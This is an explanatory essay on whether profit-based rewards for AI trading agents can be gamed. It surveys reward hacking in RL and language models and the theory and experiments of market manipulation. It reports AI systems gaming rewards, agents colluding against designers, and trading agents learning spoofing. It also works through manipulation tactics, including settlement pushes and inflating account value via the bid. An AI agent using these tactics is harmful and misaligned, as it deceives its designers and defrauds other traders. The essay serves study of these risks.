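# Can a reward set by other traders be gamed? Evidence from market manipulation

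## What it means to game a reward set by a market

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent does something, receives a number called the reward signal, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever makes that number larger. "Reward signal" also covers a score that people use to judge an agent after training. Usually a designer writes the formula behind the number, but a market can supply it instead if the agent has money and an account on an exchange, and its profit is used as the reward. Developers have begun to do this with language models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that the market's payoff rule is the reward for any agent that learns by trading.

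Rewards set by a market are attractive partly because designers' formulas have a poor record. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward in a way that does not deliver what the designer wanted. The standard example comes from the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats and earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising the people who built them.

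Language models also game their rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

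In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) give a general argument for why patching the formula never fully prevents gaming. They suppose that good work has N dimensions and that the evaluation measures only K of them. The designer gives dimension i weight w_i, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r_i. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent relative to the designer's own aims. The agent then acts as if a measured dimension had weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w_i. Since effort is limited, the unmeasured dimensions get less of it than the designer would choose. The proof establishes the direction of this effect but not its size, which could be trivial when λ is near zero.

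A market seems to avoid this problem because nobody fixes K in advance. Anyone who notices something the price doesn't reflect can trade on it.

### From orders to a price, and from a price to a reward

Most modern exchanges run on an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, with their prices and sizes. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) defines the bid b(t) as the highest price of any standing buy order at time t, and the ask a(t) as the lowest price of any standing sell order. The gap between them is the spread, and their average, [a(t) + b(t)]/2, is the mid price. A new buy order priced at or above the ask, or a new sell order priced at or below the bid, trades immediately at the price of the order already waiting. Otherwise it joins the list.

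Gould and colleagues give an example order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. Buyers want two units at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48. A trader who sells four units at once gets $1.50 each for the first two, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the fourth, a total of $5.97, and lowers the bid to $1.48. Economists call the change a trade makes to the price its price impact, and split it into a permanent part, which lasts, and a temporary part, a cost that falls on that trade alone.

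Someone still has to turn prices into a score. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for contracts on future events. It ranked the models by account value, which is cash plus all holdings valued at the current bid. Using the bid is cautious because it is the price a seller could get right away.

Valuing holdings at the bid also lets an agent raise its own score without trading. In the example book, a new offer to buy at $1.51 raises the bid by a cent. An agent that already held 1,000 units and posted that offer itself would raise its account value by $10. If the score is read at that moment, the gain counts, even though the agent could never sell 1,000 units at $1.51. The Prediction Arena models could not do this, but only because a rule limited them to orders that fill at once, not because other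 traders prevented it.

### The case for letting the market decide

A market pays traders to correct its mistakes, whereas nobody was paid to report the lagoon in CoastRunners. Scott Alexander's *Prediction Market FAQ* describes a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win an election, at a time when a trusted forecaster puts their chance at 90%. A trader who buys at 45 cents expects to double the money. At 60 cents the expected multiple is still 1.5, and buying remains profitable in expectation until the price reaches 90 cents. More generally, a trader who believes the chance is p and sees a price q expects to earn p − q per contract by buying, so larger pricing errors offer larger expected profits.

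Deception also looks unpromising on this account, because traders lose money when someone fools them and so have a strong reason to learn to avoid it. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, the economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that manipulators should make prices more accurate, because their trades carry no information about value. Informed traders can profit by trading against them, and that profit attracts more informed traders.

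Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add a manipulator to a standard model of trading. The manipulator wants the price to be close to a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for its expected value, so the average target has no effect on prices. Making the target less predictable can raise the average accuracy of prices, because it makes being informed more profitable.

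An agent's counterparty is also less and less likely to be a gullible amateur. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, estimates that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60 to 70% of share trading volume in the United States and other large markets. An agent looking for weaknesses in those markets therefore faces systems that are doing the same to it.

Zhang and colleagues write that live markets provide a ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". They reason that profit requires being right where the crowd is wrong, so a winning contract bought at 20 cents is much stronger evidence of an edge than one bought at 99 cents. But they say their agents' positions were too small to move prices materially, so the experiment could show little about what an agent with larger positions would do.

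Hanson acknowledges that a manipulator who buys will push the price up if everyone else's actions stay the same. The prospect of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average by drawing in informed traders beforehand. A market could therefore be more accurate over a year because manipulators exist, but still show a wrong price on the afternoon that decides an agent's reward.

### When does a profit count as gaming?

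An agent games a market reward when the reward rises without the accurate prices, useful forecasts or honest service that the designer wanted. "The designer" here means someone who chose profit as the reward because it was supposed to track one of those things. (A firm that wants money and nothing else gets exactly what it asked for from an agent that earns it by deceit. The harm then falls on other people.)

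This test differs from the legal one, which defines market manipulation as trading or acting to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. A manipulator who loses money on the attempt has not gamed the reward, because the reward fell. Some lawful profits, however, are close to gaming. Chen and colleagues note that at a scale of milliseconds the prices of related assets stop moving together, and the fastest trader collects the difference. They also cite an old observation in economics that trading early on news everyone is about to hear earns a private profit and does little for anybody else.

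An agent can also earn a high reward by luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models through three historical US stock markets, for a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for a median 78% of the return, and no run showed a significant return beyond that. An agent that simply holds risky shares through a rally will score well without forecasting anything. A high score due to chance is not gaming, because nothing the agent did produced it. If training had taught the agent to take on a lot of market risk, whether that counted as gaming would depend on what the designer meant to reward.

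The hardest case may be order anticipation, which *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), discusses. A pension fund buys a large block of shares in pieces, which leaves a pattern. A learning algorithm can recognise the pattern and buy first, so that the fund pays more. It uses no inside information and places no false orders, and predicting what others will buy is arguably most of what traders do. The objection is that the algorithm has predicted the fund's needs without learning anything about the company. The AFM worries that adaptive algorithms could do this so consistently that trading costs depart from those of ordinary competition, and it calls for further discussion without ruling on the practice. A reasonable test seems to be whether the price falls back once the fund has finished buying. If it does, the algorithm's trades added no information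 about the company's value, and the profit looks more like gaming than skill.

A trader can also make a forecast come true. The blogger Lsusr, in *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, imagines a market on whether Lsusr will publish a post tomorrow. Lsusr buys "yes" at any price below $1.00, publishes, and keeps the difference without risk. The price ends up perfectly accurate, but whoever funded the market wanted a forecast and instead paid Lsusr to publish a post.

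### Traders adapt, rules stay put

The argument for markets is about traders, but a market reward also depends on rules that turn trades into a number. A matching rule determines which orders trade with each other, and a closing-price formula calculates one official price from trading at the end of a session. A settlement price fixes what a contract pays. An oracle is the source or procedure that supplies a contract with the price or outcome. Unlike traders, who can learn from being exploited, these rules stay the same until a person changes them.

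Other traders can counter some abuses of a rule. If they expect someone to force up a closing price, they can sell as that person buys, provided they have the money and notice in time. A bad oracle is worse because it reverses their incentive. Once traders expect the oracle to report the wrong outcome, they profit by betting on that outcome, and anyone who bets on the true one loses money.

Chen and colleagues encountered a rule of this sort in a simulated prediction market, where a sponsor paid a monitor to report evidence about the contracts. When the sponsor paid per report rather than for new evidence, the monitor filled the record with repeats. Wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world, although traders were active throughout. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) raises a similar concern about markets in which AI agents compete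 for users, since an agent can win by exploiting the metric or the system that routes users to it.

Adaptation can also fail, because agents that learn from each other can learn to cooperate against the designer. Dharna and colleagues describe a training method called PAIRED, in which the reward comes entirely from competition between agents. One agent sets tasks for two others and earns more the further the second finishes ahead of the first. This should lead it to set tasks that are hard but possible. Researchers tried the method on simulated robots, with the task-setter applying physical forces to the other two agents. The task-setter appeared to learn to tell them apart, and it pushed the first much harder than the second. This widened the gap and raised its reward, but training failed. The researchers never fully established how it told the two apart.

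The main tactics differ in which part of the market they exploit.

| Tactic | What the agent does | Part it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| False orders (spoofing) | Places orders it intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand | Participants |
| Pushing a price for a linked position | Moves one price, even at a loss, because a holding elsewhere gains more | Often a closing or settlement rule |
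| Pump and dump | Buys, talks the price up, sells to those who follow | Participants |
| Wash trading | Trades with itself or a partner to create the appearance of activity | Participants, or a rule that pays for volume |
| Altering the oracle | Tampers with the source that reports the price or outcome | Rules |
| Collusion | Holds prices in its favour together with supposed rivals | Participants |

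A trading agent can learn to manipulate a market without being told how. The AFM describes how a selling algorithm might discover by trial and error that placing buy orders first improves its selling price. It adds that a model "does not assess whether this behaviour is misleading." *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites an agent that learned, in simulation, to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only goal was profit.

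### Who corrects a distortion, and how fast

Correction time is how long a distortion lasts before other traders, a rule change or a sanction removes it.

Traders can correct a false price quickly. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to the AFM, the S&P 500 share index swung within minutes from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then lost the gain. Whether or not anyone planned it, people who sold near the top kept their money. Correcting a price helps the next person who relies on it but does not take back the reward, and by then a learning agent has already trained on the profitable trade. Correction by traders discourages a tactic only when it comes early enough, or makes the attempt expensive enough, that the tactic loses money overall.

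Traders who keep losing may also leave. Chen and colleagues report that on Euronext Amsterdam the continuous order book's share of investors' trading in large companies fell from 65% to under 45% between 2020 and 2025, as orders moved to the closing auction. They interpret this as investors choosing to avoid continuous trading. The move protects these investors but leaves fewer of them to keep the continuous price accurate.

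A rule change can stop a tactic from working. To keep traders from profiting by being faster than others, economists have proposed batch auctions, in which an exchange gathers orders over a short interval and fills them all at a single price. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, this turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2. The protection disappeared when they had Claude models read the news and trade, so a rule that works with one population of traders may need to be revised for another.

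Exchanges, regulators and courts can impose sanctions that take back the profit. The AFM holds that firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. But because the firm pays the fine, the agent behaves differently only if the firm then changes its reward, limits or training, and the AFM warns that later retraining can gradually undo these safeguards.

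## Theory: when moving a price pays

Other traders deter a tactic only if it loses money, which depends on how prices respond to orders. A trader who buys pushes the price up, but must sell to take a profit, and selling pushes the price back down. In the simplest models the two effects cancel, and the trader loses the trading costs. Most of the theory of manipulation concerns when the effects don't cancel, or when the trader doesn't care whether they do.

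### Where price impact comes from

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) explains price impact with a model of three kinds of trader. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers take the other side of these orders but see only the total, so they can't tell how much of it came from the insider.

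Competition drives the market makers' expected profit to zero, so they set the price at their best estimate of the value given the total order. Let the value v have mean p₀ and variance Σ₀, and let the noise traders' order u have mean zero and variance σ². If the price rises by λ for each unit ordered, an insider who orders x expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ. The market makers, knowing that the insider reasons this way, choose the λ that makes their estimate correct on average. The two requirements together give

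x = β(v − p₀), with β = √(σ²/Σ₀)

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = ½√(Σ₀/σ²)

Kyle calls 1/λ the depth of the market, meaning the size of the order needed to move the price by a dollar. An order moves the price more when the insider is likely to know something valuable, and less when there is a lot of noise trading to conceal the insider's orders.

Suppose the value has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the value is $110 buys 1,000 shares, expects to pay $105 a share, and expects to make $5,000. Someone who knows nothing and buys 1,000 shares as a bluff also expects to pay $105 a share, but the shares are worth $100 on average, so the expected loss is $5,000.

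The bluffer might hope to resell before anyone learns the value. Kyle's version with many rounds of trading covers this case. Moving the price would be profitable if the market became deeper later, because the trader could buy when each share moved the price a lot and sell when each share moved it only a little. Profits would then be unlimited, which is impossible in equilibrium. As the rounds get closer together, depth has to become constant. Each share sold in a quick round trip then lowers the price by as much as each share bought raised it, so the trader earns nothing.

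Kyle's market makers know how much noise trading to expect and how much the insider is likely to know. The model describes a market in which everyone has already adapted, and does not show how long that takes. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026) points out another limitation of work in this tradition: the noise traders ignore the price. If some of them bought because the price was rising, a bluffer would have people to sell to.

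### When a round trip makes money

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) start with a trader who has no opinion about where the price is going but has closely studied how prices respond to trades. This is a fair description of an agent that learns only from its profits. Huberman and Stanzl define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit, and ask how prices must respond to trades to rule it out.

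If the price response doesn't change over time, its permanent part must be linear in trade size. An order twice as large must move the price twice as far, and a sale must move it as far as a purchase of the same size. The proof gives a way to exploit each departure from this rule. If purchases move the price more than sales, the trader buys repeatedly and then sells repeatedly. If large orders move the price more than proportionally, the trader buys in blocks and sells in small pieces. If they move it less than proportionally, the trader does the reverse. The gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while the costs grow more slowly, so a long enough sequence makes money.

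If the permanent part of the price impact is linear, the temporary part can take many shapes, as long as the trader pays at least half of each trade's permanent impact.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses a simple model to test whether a learning agent finds such round trips. A trade of size v moves all later prices by θ·v^δ and incurs a temporary cost of κv². In the example below, κ = θ, and a trader buys 0.1 units four times and then sells 0.4. The table gives the price just before each trade, relative to the starting price.

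| Trade | Linear impact (δ = 1) | Concave impact (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 0.1 | 0.1θ | 0.316θ |
| Buy 0.1 | 0.2θ | 0.632θ |
| Buy 0.1 | 0.3θ | 0.949θ |
| Sell 0.4 | 0.4θ | 1.265θ |

With linear impact, the four purchases cost 0.1 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)θ = 0.06θ above the starting price. The sale brings in 0.4 × 0.4θ = 0.16θ, for a gain of 0.1θ before temporary costs. Those costs are κ × (4 × 0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.2κ, or 0.2θ, so the trader expects to lose 0.1θ.

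With concave impact, the purchases cost 0.1 × (0 + 0.316 + 0.632 + 0.949)θ, or about 0.190θ. The sale brings in 0.4 × 1.265θ, or about 0.506θ. Subtracting the same temporary costs of 0.2θ from the gain of 0.316θ leaves the trader with an expected profit of about 0.116θ.

The trader profits by splitting the purchase but not the sale. Four small purchases raise the price by 1.265θ, while a single purchase of 0.4 would raise it by only 0.632θ. The sale lowers later prices by 0.632θ, but by then the trader has nothing left to sell. The price ends up 0.632θ above where it started. Buying 0.4 at once and selling it in four pieces loses about 0.137θ.

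With linear impact, the expected result of any round trip in this model is −(κ − θ/2) times the sum of the squared trade sizes. Trade size therefore changes the amount but not the sign, and the trader can't expect to profit as long as κ is at least θ/2. This is the same threshold as Huberman and Stanzl's "half of its own permanent impact". *A Stochastic Thermodynamics Approach to Price Impact and Round-Trip Arbitrage* (2025) gives the continuous-time version, where the linear permanent part cancels exactly and only the temporary costs remain.

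With concave impact, shrinking every trade reduces the costs faster than the gain, so small enough trades make money however large κ is. If κ were ten times θ, the same pattern would still be profitable with purchases below 0.0025. In practice, a fixed fee or a minimum order size would probably eliminate profits that small. The original pattern loses money when scaled up by more than 2.5 times.

Even when price impact is linear, a trader can profit from moving the price if the slope changes over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which a stock starts at $10, each share bought in the first two periods raises the price by $1, and trades in the third period don't move it. A trader who buys one share at $11 and another at $12 can sell both at $12, making $1. Buying q shares each time makes q² dollars. So manipulation can pay if market depth, the number of shares it takes to move the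 price by a given amount, rises too quickly. An agent that learned when other people's orders make a market deeper could exploit this.

### Does this describe real markets?

Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a large empirical literature in which the immediate impact of individual trades is concave. If accurate, these estimates suggest that traders could profit just by moving the price. Huberman and Stanzl conclude from similar estimates that either traders have left some of these opportunities unexploited or the estimates are misspecified, for instance because they mix temporary impact with permanent impact or ignore changes over time. Their theorem tests whether a model of price impact is consistent with a market where such profits are impossible, but it can't establish that a given market is like that.

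Impact may also fade gradually instead of splitting into a permanent part and a temporary part. Gatheral's *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (2010) showed that the shape of the impact and the way it fades then constrain each other. If impact decays exponentially, losing the same fraction in every interval, only linear impact rules out profitable round trips. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) reports a broader result from later work, that nonlinear impact allows profitable round trips under any decay curve that starts at a finite value. Concave impact can therefore rule them out only if the curve is infinite at the instant of the trade and then falls very steeply.

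Other models produce concave impact without allowing profitable round trips. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014), a trader who reverses a large order faces considerably more impact than the usual decay model predicts, so exiting is expensive. In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), the price responds linearly to net orders, and the concavity comes from counterparties who trade against any price displacement. Round trips in that model never have a negative expected cost, at least when costs are measured in log prices. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) likewise finds that a large order can have a concave permanent effect overall without allowing a profitable round trip.

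A concave impact curve is poor evidence on its own that a market can be pumped, because that depends on how the market responds when the trader turns around. The curve is a much bigger problem in a simulator. A developer who fits a concave permanent impact to data and trains an agent on it may have built the money pump into the training environment, and the 2014 paper warns that trading algorithms based on such models would become unstable. The agent could then score very well by exploiting a mistake that no real counterparty would make.

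### Being mistaken for someone who knows

The round trips above rely on a fixed response to orders. Allen and Gale (1992) asked whether an uninformed trader could profit from traders who think for themselves, just by buying and selling shares. They found that this is possible even when everyone reasons correctly and maximises expected utility, provided investors think the buyer might be informed.

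Suppose that a share is worth $10 normally and $14 if good news is on its way, and that three out of four large buyers know of such news. After a large purchase, a reasonable investor values the share at ¾ × $14 + ¼ × $10 = $13. A bluffer, who has no news, can buy at an average of $11.50 and sell at a profit, as long as informed buyers sometimes sell at that point too, so that selling doesn't give the bluff away. The $13 valuation allows for bluffing, because investors know that some buyers are bluffing but can't tell which ones.

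Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, offer a reason why a sale might reveal less information than a purchase. People who sell because they need cash often can't choose when to trade, while people who buy for ordinary reasons usually can. These buyers cluster at times when they are unlikely to trade against someone informed. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from someone with information, so it moves the price more.

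Huberman and Stanzl's result rules out this asymmetry, in which purchases move the price more than sales do. If each 100-share purchase raises the price of a $10 stock by 2 cents and each 100-share sale lowers it by 1 cent, a trader can buy ten lots at an average of $10.11 and sell them at an average of $10.145, for a profit of $35 before fees. Trading more lots would increase the profit, and the trader doesn't need to know anything about the company.

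*Behavior Based Manipulation* models a market where investors are more reluctant to sell shares that have lost money than shares that have gained, and arbitrageurs have limited power to correct prices. In this market, a manipulator can profit by buying shares, pushing the price up and then selling. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes how an insider might also bluff by trading against their own information to interfere with how the market finds a price.

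James Peck reaches the opposite result in a model without noise traders. Some informed players start with long positions, which gain if the price rises, and others with short positions, which gain if it falls. The two groups try to mislead consumers in opposite directions, but the first-period price still reveals the truth, and the players who bought lose money on their purchases. This result depends on a limit on short selling, without which the model has no equilibrium where prices reveal the truth.

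Bluffing is also profitable only if bluffers are fairly rare. In the $10 share example, if only one large buyer in four were informed, investors would value the share at $11 after a large purchase, and the bluffer who paid $11.50 would lose money. So traders can make bluffing unprofitable by becoming more sceptical of large purchases, without identifying the manipulators, but prices then respond less to informed buyers too.

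### Holding something else that gains

All of this assumes that the trader profits from the trades themselves. A trader with a linked position can lose money on the trades and still profit overall.

*Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022) shows when someone who already holds N units of an asset should find it worth trading to raise the price. If a round trip of N_r units costs ΔC per unit and leaves the price higher by ΔS, it is worth doing when N × ΔS ≥ N_r × ΔC. For example, someone who holds 10,000 units and spends $500 on a round trip in 500 of them comes out ahead if the price ends up more than 5 cents higher. The paper suggests that such trading is especially tempting in cryptocurrency, where a project's survival can depend on its rank by market value.

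The holder's gain is only on paper, though, and selling 10,000 units would push the price back down. A cash-settled contract avoids this problem because it pays out money according to an official price, so its holder can collect without selling anything. In a 1992 model of futures contracts by the economists Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi, a trader with no information can expect to profit by taking a futures position and then trading in the underlying market to move the settlement price.

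Say a stock trades at $50, and buying or selling 100 shares moves the price by a cent. A trader holds a contract that pays the closing price minus $50 on each of 100,000 shares. Just before the close, the trader buys 5,000 shares at an average of $50.25, and the stock closes at $50.50. By the next morning other traders have realized there was no news, and the price is back at $50. Selling the 5,000 shares pushes it down to $49.50, so the trader gets $49.75 on average. The trader loses $2,500 on the shares and makes $50,000 on the contract.

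More generally, let the contract cover H shares, let the trader buy x shares, and let λ again be the price impact per share. The contract gains λxH, and the shares lose λx². The net result, λx(H − x), is positive for any x smaller than H. The first few shares cost almost nothing to push with, but each of them raises the payout on the whole contract. So, ignoring fees and penalties, anyone with such a contract has a reason to push at least a little. The most profitable push uses H/2 shares and earns λH²/4, which means that doubling the contract quadruples the temptation. (For the 100,000-share contract, this would mean buying 50,000 shares and moving the price by $5, which people would presumably notice.)

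The other traders in this example did correct the price, and quickly. They were still too late, because the contract had already paid out.

A seller who expected the push would charge for it, so the scheme works only if the trader can buy the contract without revealing the plan. This is easier when many other people are trading the same contract for ordinary reasons. In India, cases over share-index options from 2023 to 2026 concern positions of this kind.

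Two ordinary assets can be linked in the same way if trading one moves the other but not vice versa. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, buying a share of A raises A by $1 and B by 50 cents, while buying a share of B raises only B, by $1. The trader buys three shares of B and then eight of A, one at a time, which lifts B by another $4. The trader then sells the B shares for a $9 profit and the A shares for an $8 loss. To rule out such a profitable round trip, A's effect on B has to equal B's effect on A. A settlement formula is about as far from this symmetry as possible, because the contract's payout follows the share price exactly, while trading in the contract may not move the share price at all.

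When an agent is scored by the value of its account, its holdings are always a linked position. Its score works like a contract that settles in cash when someone reads the price, with H equal to those holdings.

### The argument that manipulators improve prices

The manipulator in Hanson and Oprea's model trades for profit like everyone else but also wants the price to be close to a private target. This preference is quadratic, so missing the target by 10 cents is four times as bad for the manipulator as missing it by 5 cents. The rest of the model is similar to Kyle's, whose formulas show where the extra accuracy comes from.

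In Kyle's model with a single round of trading, the price reflects exactly half of the insider's information, however much noise trading there is. More noise by itself doesn't change the price's accuracy, because the market becomes deeper and the insider trades more, and the two effects cancel. It does increase the insider's expected profit, which is ½√(Σ₀σ²), where Σ₀ is the prior variance of the asset's value and σ² is the variance of noise trading.

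With the numbers used earlier, the insider expects to make $5,000. A manipulator whose orders are as variable as the noise traders' and independent of them raises this to about $7,070. Suppose that learning the asset's value takes $6,000 of research, and that market makers can see whether anyone has done it. Without the manipulator, nobody does the research, so the price reflects none. The manipulator unintentionally makes the research profitable, so somebody does it and the variance of the pricing error falls by half.

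*Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version, lists several of the assumptions. Traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about expected profit and not about how much profit might vary. They can put more effort into gathering information when doing so pays better. They are unsure what the manipulator wants, but they take the manipulator into account.

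In a thin market, the second of these fails first. If noise orders had a standard deviation of 20 shares instead of 1,000, being informed would be worth $100, which buys very little research. A large manipulator would raise that figure, so thin markets arguably have the most to gain from one, but only if traders expect the manipulator early enough to do the research. If someone attacks an obscure contract once, in the last hour, nobody will have had a reason to prepare.

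Traders also have to be right, on average, about what the manipulator will do. If they expect the manipulator to buy 1,000 shares to push the price up, they subtract those shares, and the price is unaffected. If they expect no manipulation and the manipulator buys 1,000 shares, the price in the running example is $5 too high.

The argument depends heavily on the insider being risk-neutral. Kyle notes that extra noise trading leaves prices no less stable only because the insider responds by trading more, and that a risk-averse insider would not fully offset it. A shortage of money limits informed traders in much the same way. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is really worth 40 cents, and a manipulator spends $1 million holding it at 60 cents, buying about 1.67 million contracts. Those who sell to the manipulator must put up 40 cents per contract to cover a possible loss,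 or about $667,000 in total. They expect to make about $333,000, a 50% return. But if informed traders have only $100,000 between them, they can sell only 250,000 contracts, and the price stays at 60 cents.

The manipulator's budget also matters. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who wants to raise the predicted probability of an event and doesn't care about profit or loss. Their market uses a scoring rule, a formula that pays traders according to how much they improve the forecast. The manipulator's best strategy is to trade like someone who has received very strong evidence for the event, varying which evidence they pretend to have so that other traders can't simply discount it. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far the price can move at a given time.

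The theory gives reasonable grounds for confidence in a busy market where participants expect manipulation and well-funded traders have enough time to do their research, but very little reason for confidence in a thinly traded contract with a deadline.

### Prices that decide something

People often use prices to make decisions, which gives anyone who cares about the decision a linked position. Suppose a committee will fund a company's project if a contract on the project's success trades at 50 cents or more. The contract is worth 40 cents, and buying 20,000 contracts would raise the price to 51. The company would pay an average of 45.5 cents per contract, for an expected loss of 5.5 cents × 20,000 = $1,100. That is cheap if the funding is worth $100,000 to the company. The cost of moving the price depends on how heavily the contract is traded, while the reward depends on how much is at stake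 in the decision, and the two need not be in proportion. A fixed threshold strengthens the incentive to manipulate, because the last cent needed to reach it is worth the entire $100,000.

The decision can also change the value of the asset itself. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) studies a firm whose managers use its share price to help decide whether to invest. Suppose the shares are worth $100 if the firm goes ahead with a good investment and $90 if it doesn't. A trader with no information borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at an average of $98, pushing the price down to $96. Normally, buying the shares back would cost at least as much as the sale raised. But the managers see the lower price as a sign that someone knows of a problem, and they cancel the investment. The shares drop to $90. Buying back 1,000 shares pushes the price up to $94,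 so the trader pays an average of $92 and makes $6,000.

Other traders have no error to correct here, because the shares really are worth less by the end. The same trick doesn't work for a buyer, because pushing the price up encourages the firm to make bad investments, which reduce the value of the buyer's shares.

Some markets built to guide decisions let traders bet on what would happen under each option. They refund every trade on the options not chosen, because nobody can observe how those would have turned out. A trader who wants an option rejected can sell its contract until the low price makes the option look hopeless. If the decision makers then reject it, the trader gets the stake back and loses no money.

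## Experiments with human traders: do planted price moves last?

Researchers can measure how quickly traders correct a false price by creating one themselves. They make a trade that isn't based on any information about the event, then watch how other traders respond. If the case for market rewards is right, those traders should trade against the planted move and soon bring the price back. In the experiments, traders corrected the price within minutes in some markets, but in others they had reversed only half of the planted move after two months.

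### Racetrack bets and a laboratory market

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at horse racing tracks and then cancelled them. The tracks used pari-mutuel betting, in which the winners share a pool of money, so a large bet on a horse visibly shortens its odds. Camerer compared each horse with another in the same race that had started at similar odds. The bets drew slightly more money to the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that the effect was gone within about 20.

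Most of the correction probably came from the cancellation itself, because taking a bet out of the pool removes its direct effect on the odds. The experiment could therefore detect only whether other bettors had followed the bet or bet against it. Camerer concluded that some bettors inferred information from the bets, others did not, and their reactions roughly offset each other. Camerer (1996), an earlier version under the same title, had concluded more firmly that bettors did not mistakenly infer information. The difference matters to a manipulator because, if the reactions offset each other only on average, someone who could pick out races with more followers than sceptics might succeed.

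Bettors also had a reason to ignore an early bet. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, point out that a winning pari-mutuel bet pays less when more money goes on the same horse. Someone with inside information should wait until the last moment to bet, so a large bet long before the race probably doesn't come from an insider.

In a laboratory market that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, some traders were paid extra depending on the median price. This gave them a linked position, and they could adapt as they traded, which Camerer couldn't do with his bets. Rhode and Strumpf report that these traders failed to make prices worse at predicting. However, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, note that prices in that market didn't fully reflect the traders' information even without manipulators,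 so there was less accuracy to lose. The result also doesn't show how long a distortion lasts, because it concerns only accuracy.

### Planted trades and suspected attacks in election markets

Rhode and Strumpf planted their own trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, during the 2000 US presidential election. One type of contract paid out if a candidate won the most votes nationally, and another paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. On eleven evenings, roughly ten days apart, one of the two researchers bought or sold, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the side. A typical trade put $240 into the winner contract, equal to 28% of its average daily trading, or $120 into the vote-share contract, equal to 181% of its average daily trading.

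On average, the trades moved the contracts' prices by 4% in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of this change within two hours and all of it within twelve. Rhode and Strumpf chose to trade late in the evening, when few people were watching, so other traders might have undone the same price changes faster during the day.

Some of the moves lasted longer. In the second half of the experiment, when the market was larger, the trades moved prices by 8%. About 4% remained after five hours, and prices took a day to recover fully. Rhode and Strumpf suspect that the people who joined late were less experienced. Trades in both contracts at once also affected prices for about a day. These looked more like informed trades, since someone with real news would want to trade both. When the researchers traded only one contract, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that people did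 not take the trade as news. Each of these comparisons rests on a handful of trades and has wide margins of error.

Rhode and Strumpf also examined two apparent attacks on TradeSports, an online exchange in Dublin, during the 2004 presidential campaign. On September 13, heavy selling lowered the price of contracts on George W. Bush's re-election by 13 points over 14 minutes. On October 15, a single trader sold the contracts so heavily that the price fell from 54 points to 10 within three minutes. By their statistical test, the price was back within its normal range about 45 minutes after the selling stopped in September, and three minutes after it stopped in October.

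If the October seller had bought the contracts back at once, the loss would have been at least $2,700, but newspapers reported the fall in price. Rhode and Strumpf note that a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000, while the attack required about $21,000. They don't know the seller's motive. If it was publicity, the seller got it even though the price recovered within minutes.

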